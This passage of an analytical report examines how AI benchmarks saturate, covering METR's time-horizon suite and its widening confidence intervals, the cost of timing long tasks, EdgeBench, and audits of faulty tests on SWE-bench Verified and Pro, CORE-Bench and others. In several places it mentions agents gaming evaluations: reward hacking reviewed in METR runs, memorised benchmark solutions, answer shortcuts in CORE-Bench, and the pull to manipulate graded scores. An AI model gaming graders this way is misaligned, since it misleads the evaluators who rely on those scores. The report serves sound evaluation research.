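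Scores on OSWorld-Verified, in which agents operate a desktop computer, were also close together by mid-2026. R&D World lists three Anthropic models between 85.0% and 85.4% and a fourth at 83.4%.

### Agent tests beside question sets

Nothing in the table suggests that agent benchmarks last longer than other benchmarks. The odds of success doubled about as quickly on SWE-bench Verified as on Humanity's Last Exam, and twice as quickly on SWE-bench Pro. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, took longest to reach 90%.

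However, GPQA's history starts in 2023, when agents' time horizons were doubling about every seven months, while SWE-bench Pro has existed only during the recent period of faster doubling. Whatever its format, a benchmark released in 2023 could not saturate until models that could do well on it were developed.

Starting scores are also not directly comparable across benchmarks, because random guessing gives about 25% on GPQA and almost nothing on a software task. After a correction for guessing, GPT-4's initial 38.8% on GPQA corresponds to knowing about 18% of the answers, and the latest 94.5% to about 93%. The correction shortens the doubling time from 6.5 months to 5.3.

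Benchmark builders also select for difficulty. Humanity's Last Exam (Phan et al.) accepted only questions that leading models of the time had failed, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 discarded easier tasks. Models failed some of the selected tasks by bad luck, so the first score understates what they could do, and part of the later rise would have occurred even if models had not improved. Stricter selection makes this effect larger, which makes the 8% on Humanity's Last Exam a particularly poor baseline.

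The two kinds of test are harder to tell apart when models can use tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% without tools and 52.2% with them, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% and 64.5%. A model that searches the web and runs code before answering is working as an agent, even if its final answer is a single line. The rise from 8% in 2025 to 74.2% in November 2026 therefore reflects both better models and more tool use.

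On agent benchmarks, the scaffold and the computing setup add to the uncertainty. Marie's *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) compared the tables that four companies published with new models in one week of September. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, in Anthropic's figures and 50.3% in Meta's. On OSWorld 2.0, it scored 75.4% in one table and 68.3% in another. Marie attributes gaps of this size to differences in scaffolds, tools, budgets, scoring or benchmark versions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that hardware settings alone could shift scores by more than the few points that often separate the top entries on a leaderboard. Dong and colleagues examined 57 documents that seven developers released with flagship models. They could compare only a third of the agent results with those for the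 same developer's previous flagship, because the benchmark, version, task subset or scaffold had changed.

A comparison of the same two models on several benchmarks avoids some of these problems. Here are Anthropic's scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, as listed by R&D World, with the factor by which the odds of success rose from one to the other:

| Benchmark | Type | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Rise in the odds |
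|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Agent | 88.6% | 95.5% | 2.7 times |
| SWE-bench Pro | Agent | 69.2% | 80.3% | 1.8 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Agent | 82.7% | 88.0% | 1.5 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Questions | 49.8% | 59.0% | 1.5 times |
| BrowseComp (web research, one agent) | Agent | 84.3% | 88.0% | 1.4 times |
| OSWorld-Verified | Agent | 83.4% | 85.0% | 1.1 times |

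The question set falls in the middle of the agent benchmarks, which differ more from one another than they do, as a group, from the question set. The comparison covers only one pair of models from one developer, and the small gain on OSWorld-Verified could reflect faulty grading as easily as hard tasks.

In the same listing, some benchmarks still separated leading models much better than others in June 2026. GPT-5.5 trailed Mythos 5 by 21.7 points on the agent benchmark SWE-bench Pro and by 17.6 on the question set Humanity's Last Exam without tools, but by only 6.3 on OSWorld-Verified and 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which are also agent benchmarks. The top four models in CodingFleet's comparison were within about three points of one another on GPQA Diamond.

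### Is SWE-bench Pro's rise unusually fast?

Ord's constant-hazard formula can be used to check whether general progress accounts for these climbs. It gives an agent's success rate on a task of length t as 2^(−t/H), where H is the agent's 50% time horizon. If all the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are equally long, a success rate of 23.3% means that they are 2.1 times as long as the agent's horizon, and a rate of 80.3% means that they are 0.32 times as long. The horizon must then have grown by a factor of 6.6 in eight months, which is one doubling every 2.9 months. METR's estimate for its own tasks in January 2026 was a doubling every 3.5 months, so the rise on SWE-bench Pro is only slightly faster than expected.

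On SWE-bench Verified, the same calculation gives 4.6 doublings in 22 months, or one every 4.8 months. That is between METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and its recent one.

The tasks vary in length, so their average score rises more slowly than if they were equally long. On METR's logistic curve, with the slope METR found for its own tasks, the rise on SWE-bench Pro would take about 4.5 doublings of the time horizon, or one every 1.8 months, which is twice as fast as METR measured. On SWE-bench Verified, the horizon would double every 3.4 months, close to METR's recent pace.

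General progress in agents is thus enough to explain the history of SWE-bench Verified scores on either curve. It is enough to explain the SWE-bench Pro scores only if the tasks are fairly similar in difficulty. If they vary as much as METR's do, about half of the climb, measured in doublings, must have other causes, which could include better scaffolds and training on similar tasks or leaked solutions. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which makes the final score even harder to interpret.

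## Whether longer tasks postpone the ceiling

When agents have mastered a benchmark, its makers can add longer tasks. If agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need, then at the recent pace of progress, scores on tasks ten times as long start to rise about a year later. Evaluators gain that year only if, before agents catch up, they can build the longer tasks and work out how long humans take to do them. METR extended its time-horizon suite in January 2026 and again in November, and its experience is the best evidence on how long such additions postpone saturation.

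### How METR times tasks and fits its curve

The January suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person took four hours and another took nine, it is six hours. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher usually estimates the time.

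These professionals have never seen the task before, and METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need on a familiar project. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. It also requires each task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

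METR runs each agent on each task six to eight times and reviews suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which the agent satisfies the grader in a way the task's author did not intend. METR then fits its logistic curve by choosing the values of H, the 50% time horizon, and β, the slope, that make the agent's record of successes and failures most likely. According to METR's March note on modelling, each task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

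METR calculates the confidence interval by repeating the fit on many resampled copies of the data and measuring the spread of the resulting horizons. To make each copy, it draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then runs of each task.

### Why the upper bound disappears

The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a suite can estimate it precisely only if it has tasks on both sides of the crossing. Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the crossing lies beyond them, and the estimate of how far beyond depends on a few failures. Resampled copies of the data that happen to omit those failures produce very long horizons. If the agent fails no tasks, a longer horizon always fits better, so no finite estimate exists.

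To illustrate the scale with a simplified case, suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks of 16 hours each, once per task, and the curve has a slope of 0.84, the value implied by METR's shared slope for all models. The intervals below reflect only chance variation in a sample of 20.

| Tasks solved | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 16 hours | 6 to 44 hours |
| 17 of 20 | 126 hours | 32 to 500 hours |
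| 20 of 20 | No finite value | 114 hours upwards |

With 17 tasks solved, the horizon could be anywhere from four working days to three months of work. The lower bound keeps rising, so a nearly saturated suite can still establish a minimum level of capability. But a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs the upper bound, which stops being informative before the lower bound does.

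### From 170 tasks to the 16-hour notice

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, of which 14 would take a person eight hours or more. On that suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to 21 hours. In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228 and the number of long tasks to 31. On the new suite, Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper bound of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

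That gain in precision lasted about three weeks, until METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February, with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound was therefore 5.5 times the estimate, a larger multiple than Opus 4.5 had before the expansion. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called the expanded suite "nearly saturated". On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

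The expansion also reduced the share of long tasks that people had timed. They had timed six of the 14 in the original suite but, according to METR, only five of the 31 in the new one, where the rest had estimated lengths. Lengths are therefore least certain for the tasks that evaluators most need to tell the best models apart.

Changing the tasks changed the results for the same models. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while that of an early GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used somewhat different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Evaluators who add longer tasks to a suite therefore have to rerun older models, or part of the apparent progress may come from the new tasks.

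### How far the estimate depends on the analysis

As agents solve nearly all the tasks in a suite, fewer failures remain to constrain the fitted curve, so the estimate depends more on the analyst's choices. METR learned this partly from a mistake in its fitting program, which until March 3 contained a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

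In its March note, METR tested other choices, mostly using Opus 4.6 as the example. ErnestScribbler's November re-analysis focused on the human times. The table shows how each change affects the 50% horizon.

| Change | By | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other plausible curves | METR | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | METR | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, generally within 5–10% for others |
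| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | METR | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correction for random errors in task lengths | METR | About 30% lower for leading models, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
| Failed human attempts included | ErnestScribbler | 28–47% higher |
| One systematic error in the human times | ErnestScribbler | Up to 2.3 times higher or lower |

Leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from five machine-learning research problems that METR took from RE-Bench. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. METR suspects that the model is simply good at optimisation problems, and that a horizon based on so few long tasks is bound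 to be noisy.

Random errors in task lengths tend to inflate the horizons of the best models, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. Leaving out failed human attempts lowers the horizons, because people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. If the two corrections are independent, they roughly cancel.

Most of these changes leave the estimate inside METR's interval, which was very wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. None of the roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours. ErnestScribbler reports that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only another 14%.

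The doubling time was much steadier in ErnestScribbler's analysis, moving by less than 10%, but that analysis kept the same tasks and changed how the human times were treated. When METR replaced tasks in January, the doubling time changed by about 20%. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that can't be tested with the published data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times would understate the length of those tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

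Nguyen and Fithian offer some support for extending the trend to longer tasks. Their more flexible fit to the results of 26 AI models predicted held-out results better, and it showed difficulty rising steadily with each doubling of human time above 30 minutes. But this evidence doesn't extend beyond the longest tasks tested. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing each horizon with plots showing whether human time still predicts difficulty for the models, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

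### The November update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's second extension on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The rest of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, METR added some tasks that should take people much more time than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended.

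*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete still doubles about every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, 2.5 times the length above which METR said in May that its measurements were unreliable.

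If a working week is also the 50% horizon, progress in 2026 was faster than some close observers expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

The new tasks also include work that no program can grade. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own researchers score the designs. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with that rating unless a design can pass the bar without being useful. Models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical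 arguments.

These low scores have little to do with task length. Models that finish week-long programming tasks still lag behind people at assessing philosophical arguments, which would probably take a person much less than a working week. This fits an earlier finding from METR's follow-up to its first study, that agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

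OpenAI reported a similar gap the same week as METR's update. Its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on tasks from METR's original suite. But Newsroom America describes the METR tasks as both easier and more verifiable, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to judgment.

Tasks that need judgment may therefore stay informative for longer than checkable tasks of the same length. But they are harder to use for tracking progress, because each new model takes additional hours of expert grading, and a verdict such as "borderline" is too coarse to show small improvements. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

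### The cost of timing longer tasks

Suppose an evaluator wants 50 new tasks of 32 hours and has two specialists complete each one to time it. The successful attempts take 3,200 hours, which costs $960,000 at $300 an hour. Failed attempts and building the tasks cost extra. If the new tasks raise the limit of reliable measurement from 16 hours to 32, the evaluator gains one doubling, which lasts 3.6 months at the current pace.

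The next doubling needs 64-hour tasks and twice as much human time. At this pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, and timing 50 tasks in the same way would then take 32,000 hours. More money solves only part of the problem, because hiring more people doesn't speed up one person's attempt at a task. At 40 hours a week, one person needs 3.6 months to complete a task of about 620 hours, and by then the horizon has doubled again. Agents with a 40-hour horizon would reach 620-hour tasks in about 14 months.

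Evaluators could estimate task times instead of measuring them, as METR already does for most of its long tasks. METR reckons that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt, so one attempt is only a little better than an informed guess. Under the same model of the errors, the average of two attempts would usually be within a factor of two.

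Random errors also matter less in a large set of tasks because many of them cancel, but an error shared by all the estimates remains. If researchers tend to underestimate the time for every week-long task by half, all the horizons at that length are too short. Estimated times may therefore be good enough for measuring the pace of progress, provided the bias stays constant, but a poor basis for judging whether agents can do a particular amount of work. Timing a sample of the long tasks would at least reveal a large bias, though METR's five timed tasks of eight hours or more are a very small sample.

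Evaluators can also rank models without human times. Item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. Nguyen and Fithian use it to study how difficulty for AI relates to human time, and they need human times only to convert difficulty into hours. The method avoids the need to time people for ranking, but it still requires tasks that the best models sometimes fail, because a task that every model solves doesn't help rank them.

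### Scores over a day of running time

*EdgeBench*, released in July 2026 by ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, takes a different approach. Its 134 tasks range from large changes to production software to machine-checked proofs and games, and agents can work on each for at least 12 hours. The researchers say another agent benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, averages about one hour per task by comparison. Recorded human effort on EdgeBench averages 57.2 hours per task and reaches 320 hours, for a total of about 7,700 hours, more than twice the amount in the example above. The scores do not depend on these human hours.

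An agent can test its work locally and submit it to a separate judge program, which runs hidden checks and returns a score or other feedback. The researchers also score the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result. They record the best score so far and plot how it rises with running time. Averaged over all the tasks, the curve for each of five models closely follows

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

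where t is the running time, S_max is the score the model would eventually approach, and t_mid is the time it needs to reach half of that. With a β of 1, a model would take nine times t_mid to reach 90% of its eventual score.

This is the same shape as METR's curve, and extending it beyond the data causes the same difficulty. ByteDance Seed compared four S-shaped curves, whose typical errors ranged from 0.390 to 0.404 points on a 100-point scale. These differences are too small to give much reason to prefer one curve, yet the curves flatten at different rates and so imply different eventual scores. The close fit is also less surprising because a best score so far can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the plateaus and sudden jumps on single tasks.

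Forecasts over shorter periods look more dependable. The researchers used the first 6.5 hours of each averaged run to predict the scores up to hour 12, with a typical error of less than one point. Evaluators could use such forecasts to save computing time, since running five models three times on every task for 12 hours takes more than 24,000 agent-hours.

ByteDance Seed chose tasks with ceilings too high for any agent of the time to reach, but agents that learn faster can get closer to those ceilings within the same time limit. Among leading models released since September 2025, learning speed during a run roughly doubled every three months. If that continued for a year, an agent would learn 16 times as fast, and could do in 12 hours what an agent from a year earlier would need eight days of continuous running to do.

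### Projects that split into shorter tasks

Lengthening tasks also helps only if more hours of work make a task harder, and Cotra doubts that this holds for very long tasks, which are easier to divide. Several people can't share the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game that takes a day is a little easier to divide, though its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long software project can usually be split into pieces that different people build at the same time, and work that takes several person-years nearly always can.

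In the extreme case, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some copies planning and assigning the work and others doing it. A longer project would then be more expensive but not much harder. Cotra expects this probably won't fully work. People on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that written tickets don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

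One of Cotra's colleagues has therefore proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large human team would need. A project that takes one programmer six months but a team three weeks would count as a three-week task. By that measure, a suite of month-long solo projects may contain far fewer long tasks than it does by solo completion time, and agents could master it sooner than their 50% horizons would lead us to expect.

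## Ceilings set by faulty tests and pass-or-fail grading

Graders can cause plateaus, contrary to the second assumption that scores level off only because the remaining tasks are too hard for the agents. If a grader rejects correct work, every strong agent fails the same tasks, and their scores bunch together below 100%. If it accepts incomplete work, scores rise and a careless repair counts as much as a careful one. If it gives no extra credit for exceeding a reference, such as a typical human result, an agent far above the reference ties with one that barely reaches it.

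### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

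The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the human-written fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the task description. A further 5.1% had other problems.

The task pylint-4551 shows how a test can depend on an irrelevant detail. It concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. A user asked for it to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who added this feature wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the hidden test file imports that function by name, but the user's request doesn't mention the name. If an agent adds the feature without creating a function called get_annotation, the import causes an error and every test in the file fails before it can run.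 Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude such tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI had three developers review each task for SWE-bench Verified, but this one remained.

The tests for the task sympy-18199 are too broad. The task description mentions one bug in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the human repair fixed two more bugs in that function, and the tests check all three fixes. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

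About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. But Claude Mythos 5 later scored 95.5%, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82. Some of these tasks were evidently difficult but solvable. Others may have been solvable only by a model that already knew the hidden details. OpenAI first suspected that models had this knowledge when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible.

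Faulty tests are not the only reason that agents fail the same tasks. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the 51 tasks that none of the ten best leaderboard entries solved. OpenAI's reviewers estimated in 2024 that a third of these would take an engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of all tasks in the benchmark. Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that broken tasks do not fully explain the shared failures. However, a larger repair has more unstated details that a test can depend on, so harder tasks may also be more likely to have unfair tests.

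### Why wrong rejections matter more as agents improve

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that graders had marked as failures on five benchmarks in which agents use websites or desktop software. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including every one on which the models disagreed. The grader was wrong in 15.3% of these runs. The agent had done what the task asked in 10.7%, and the task was broken in 4.7%. For example, one OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

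The rate of wrong verdicts was 21.7% for WebArena, which compares answers with stored text, and 17.5% for OSWorld. The reviewers found none among 24 runs of WorkArena, whose grader checks records in a business database. These rates are rough because the study reviewed few runs per benchmark. It sampled only failures, so it could not detect wrong passes.

As agents improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the grader's errors remain. If an agent fails half its tasks and the grader is at fault in 17.5% of those failures, then the grader has wrongly failed about 9% of all the tasks. Even if the agent learns to do every task correctly, its score can't exceed about 91%. By the time it scores 85%, more than half of its remaining failures are grading errors. This also helps explain the high rate in OpenAI's audit, which covered only tasks that a strong model often failed.

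### How SWE-bench Pro scores passed 80% with 30% of the tasks broken

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a second review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so the true number may be higher.

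*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) later repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. This count is broader than OpenAI's because a task can need repair and still be solvable. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes another revision, which started from publicly reported problems and changed 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

The best score was already 80.3% when OpenAI published its audit, above the 70% limit that would apply if 30% of the tasks were impossible. In November, LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* listed 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, a figure from Anthropic. Scores can exceed 70% partly because some faults make tasks easier. If the tests check too little, an incomplete repair can pass. The table separates these easier tasks from the other broken ones and shows how many of the latter a model must have solved to reach each score.

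| | Agent review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Tests mainly check too little | 30 | 69 |
| Other faults | 170 | 180 |
| Tasks with other faults solved at 80.3% | at least 26 | at least 36 |
| Tasks with other faults solved at 93.0% | at least 119 | at least 129 |

Weak tests therefore explain only part of the gap. A model that scores 93.0% must also have solved about 70% of the tasks whose faults should have made them harder.

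One likely reason is that an unfair test accepts some correct solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 similar tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used for training, and found that 1,091 had unfair tests. It counted a test as unfair only if the test rejected an actual alternative repair. An agent can still pass such a test if it happens to write the kind of repair the test accepts, which it can often guess from the surrounding code.

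The other likely reason is that models remember the human repair. A model that has seen it may recall a function's name or the wording of an error message, and so pass a test that is unfair to models that haven't seen the repair. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites the labs' own announcements. OpenAI mentioned evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro when it announced GPT-5.5, and Anthropic reported that its screening had flagged some of the tasks.

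The score doesn't distinguish an agent that guesses well, which is a useful skill, from one that remembers the answer and may have no useful skill. Comparing models on only the sound tasks would help, but as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI has not published its list of broken tasks.

### Tests that accept incomplete work

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the opposite error on SWE-bench Verified, wrong repairs that pass the tests. They first used a language model to write tests for code that a repair affects but the original tests never run. They then had the model write plausible but wrong repairs that passed all the existing tests, and added new tests to catch them. Finally, they regraded the 30 best leaderboard entries with the stronger tests.

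The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 repairs that had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one task, django-10973, the agent has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human repair converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' repairs skipped this step and still passed, because the original test used only a password that was already text.

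Yu and colleagues' summary of the task doesn't mention passwords in any other form. A critic could therefore call the new test too strict, as OpenAI did with the old ones. Tests written with reference to the human repair easily come to depend on its details. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found 53 with added tests that depended on details of the reference repair. They revised or removed those tests, but some of the 2,184 rejected repairs may still be correct.

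### Why the top ten agents tie

Dong, Zhan and Hu count how many levels of ability a leaderboard can distinguish by sorting agents into tiers. The best agent leads the first tier. They go down the ranking and add each agent to the current tier unless it did significantly worse than the tier's leader, in which case it starts and leads a new tier.

They compare agents task by task and repeatedly shuffle the agents' results within each task to see how large a gap chance alone could produce. They set the threshold for all pairs of agents together, so that the chance of wrongly separating even one pair stays at 5%.

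By this method, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified formed three tiers in September 2024 and a single tier two years later. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also form a single tier. On OSWorld-Verified, task-by-task results were available for seven of the top ten agents, and the leading two form a tier above the rest.

The agents tie because a few hundred pass-or-fail results are too few to separate scores this close. Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring entries in the SWE-bench Verified top thirty typically get different results on 61 tasks, but these differences nearly cancel, leaving a gap of one task. If each of the 61 differences were a coin toss, the gap would have a standard deviation of about eight tasks, so a real difference would have to be about 16 tasks, or three percentage points, to stand out. Dong, Zhan and Hu's stricter method usually detects a gap of 6.3 points,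 but no two neighbours in the top ten are more than 1.4 points apart.

Errors in the tests are even larger. Dong, Zhan and Hu found that Yu and colleagues' stronger tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's repairs that passed the original tests. Across the top thirty agents, the share ranges from 10.8% to 23.2%. An agent can therefore rank several places higher just because the original tests miss more of its mistakes.

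Better tests help only partly. With the corrected results, the number of agents tied with the leader falls from 23 to five, so the correction changes which agents appear to be the best. But it doesn't reveal the true order of agents ranked next to each other. It reverses eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores, and deleting the same share of passes at random reverses about as many. These figures depend on the stronger tests being correct. They also leave out correct solutions that the original tests rejected, an effect Dong, Zhan and Hu could only simulate.

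### Grading that stops at a human result

Even a perfectly accurate grader can create a tie if it gives no credit beyond a fixed bar. The official score for ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests, reflects the quality of each solution and separates the top ten models into three tiers. Dong, Zhan and Hu regraded the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the bar. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten became a single tier. The paired variant of the saturation index rose from 0.07 to 1.00.

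Nearly half of the runs beat the median human, but pass-or-fail grading does not record by how much. Giving credit for the margin above the median restored all three tiers, while partial credit for runs below it did not change the number of tiers. With only 40 problems, however, the data firmly support no more than two tiers.

Benchmark makers usually respond to saturation by making their benchmarks harder to pass. Dong, Zhan and Hu tried this on 46 models released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, although they had to reconstruct many of the later release dates.

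| Grading | Tiers among the earlier top ten | Tiers among the later top ten | Earlier models scoring zero on every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human's result | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the contest winner's result | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass at the bar that best separates earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Graded credit beyond the median human | 2 | 3 | 0% |

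A single pass mark distinguishes only between agents whose ability is close to it. Setting the mark at the winner's result separates the newest models, but most older models then score zero, so the benchmark can no longer show progress from one generation to the next.

For graded credit, Dong, Zhan and Hu propose a clipped log-ratio score. Let J be the quantity that a task measures, such as the speed of a program. J_base is a baseline result and J_ref a strong human or expert result. A run that passes the basic validity checks scores

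s = min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

and a run that fails them scores zero. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

As an example, suppose the task is to speed up a program and the expert made it four times as fast. The scores are then as follows:

| Speed compared with the original | Pass or fail at the expert's level | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 0 | 0 |
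| 2 times | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 1 | 1 |
| 16 times | 1 | 2 |
| 100 times | 1 | 3 |

The logarithm follows from requiring that the score not depend on the unit of measurement and that credit for successive improvements add up, so that doubling the speed twice earns twice as much as doubling it once. A linear scale would let a few tasks dominate. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks contributed 79% of the linear score, but 11% of the log-ratio score.

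The limit of 3 guards against weak references. Without it, if an expert had made a program only 0.1% faster, an agent that doubled the program's speed would score 693, and that one task would outweigh hundreds of others.

### Where graded credit does not help

A test can give graded credit only if the task has a quantity to measure. Dong, Zhan and Hu examined all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that 18 compare a measured quantity with a threshold. One of these asks the agent to speed up a database query. The test measures the running time, checks that it is below the threshold and then discards it. They found no such tasks in samples of 30 each from SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld-Verified. Most repairs are like the one for kernS, where the function either returns the right expression or doesn't.

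Even when a task's result can be measured by degree, grading it that way may not change the ranking of models much. Dong, Zhan and Hu reran 13 of the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models. On one task, every run by Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed, but the median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the baseline for Opus and 1.3 times as fast for the other two. Across all 13 tasks, graded results separated four of the six pairs of models, and pass-or-fail results separated three. With three runs per task, a difference of one pair is weak evidence that graded results give a better ranking.

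The method also adds little when agents rarely beat the reference, as in METR's data, where only 3.7% of runs did. On MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions, the pass-or-fail score split the top ten into four tiers, while the graded score split them into only three because a few extreme results added noise. On SWE-fficiency, where agents make real software run faster, partial credit for results below the expert's level helped most.

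How a benchmark combines its task scores also affects how well it separates models. SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous, but it is a harmonic mean, so failed tasks dominate it. That score put all seven models in one tier, while plain pass-or-fail grading separated them into four. A graded score also gives agents more to gain by manipulating the measurement, so validity checks must be at least as strict as with pass-or-fail grading.

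### CORE-Bench after its scores saturated

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The hardest version has 45 tasks and gives no instructions beyond the project's README file. Agents eventually came close to a perfect score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark to examine what such a score means and what evaluators can still learn from the tasks.

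A language-model search of the agents' logs, followed by manual inspection of suspicious cases, found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. In one, the stored answer to a question about the highest value on a chart was the lowest value. Twenty tasks had shortcuts that let an agent find the answer without reproducing the paper. In one, the agent could identify the blue line on a plot from the plotting program's default order of colours. Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 of the 45 had at least one problem.

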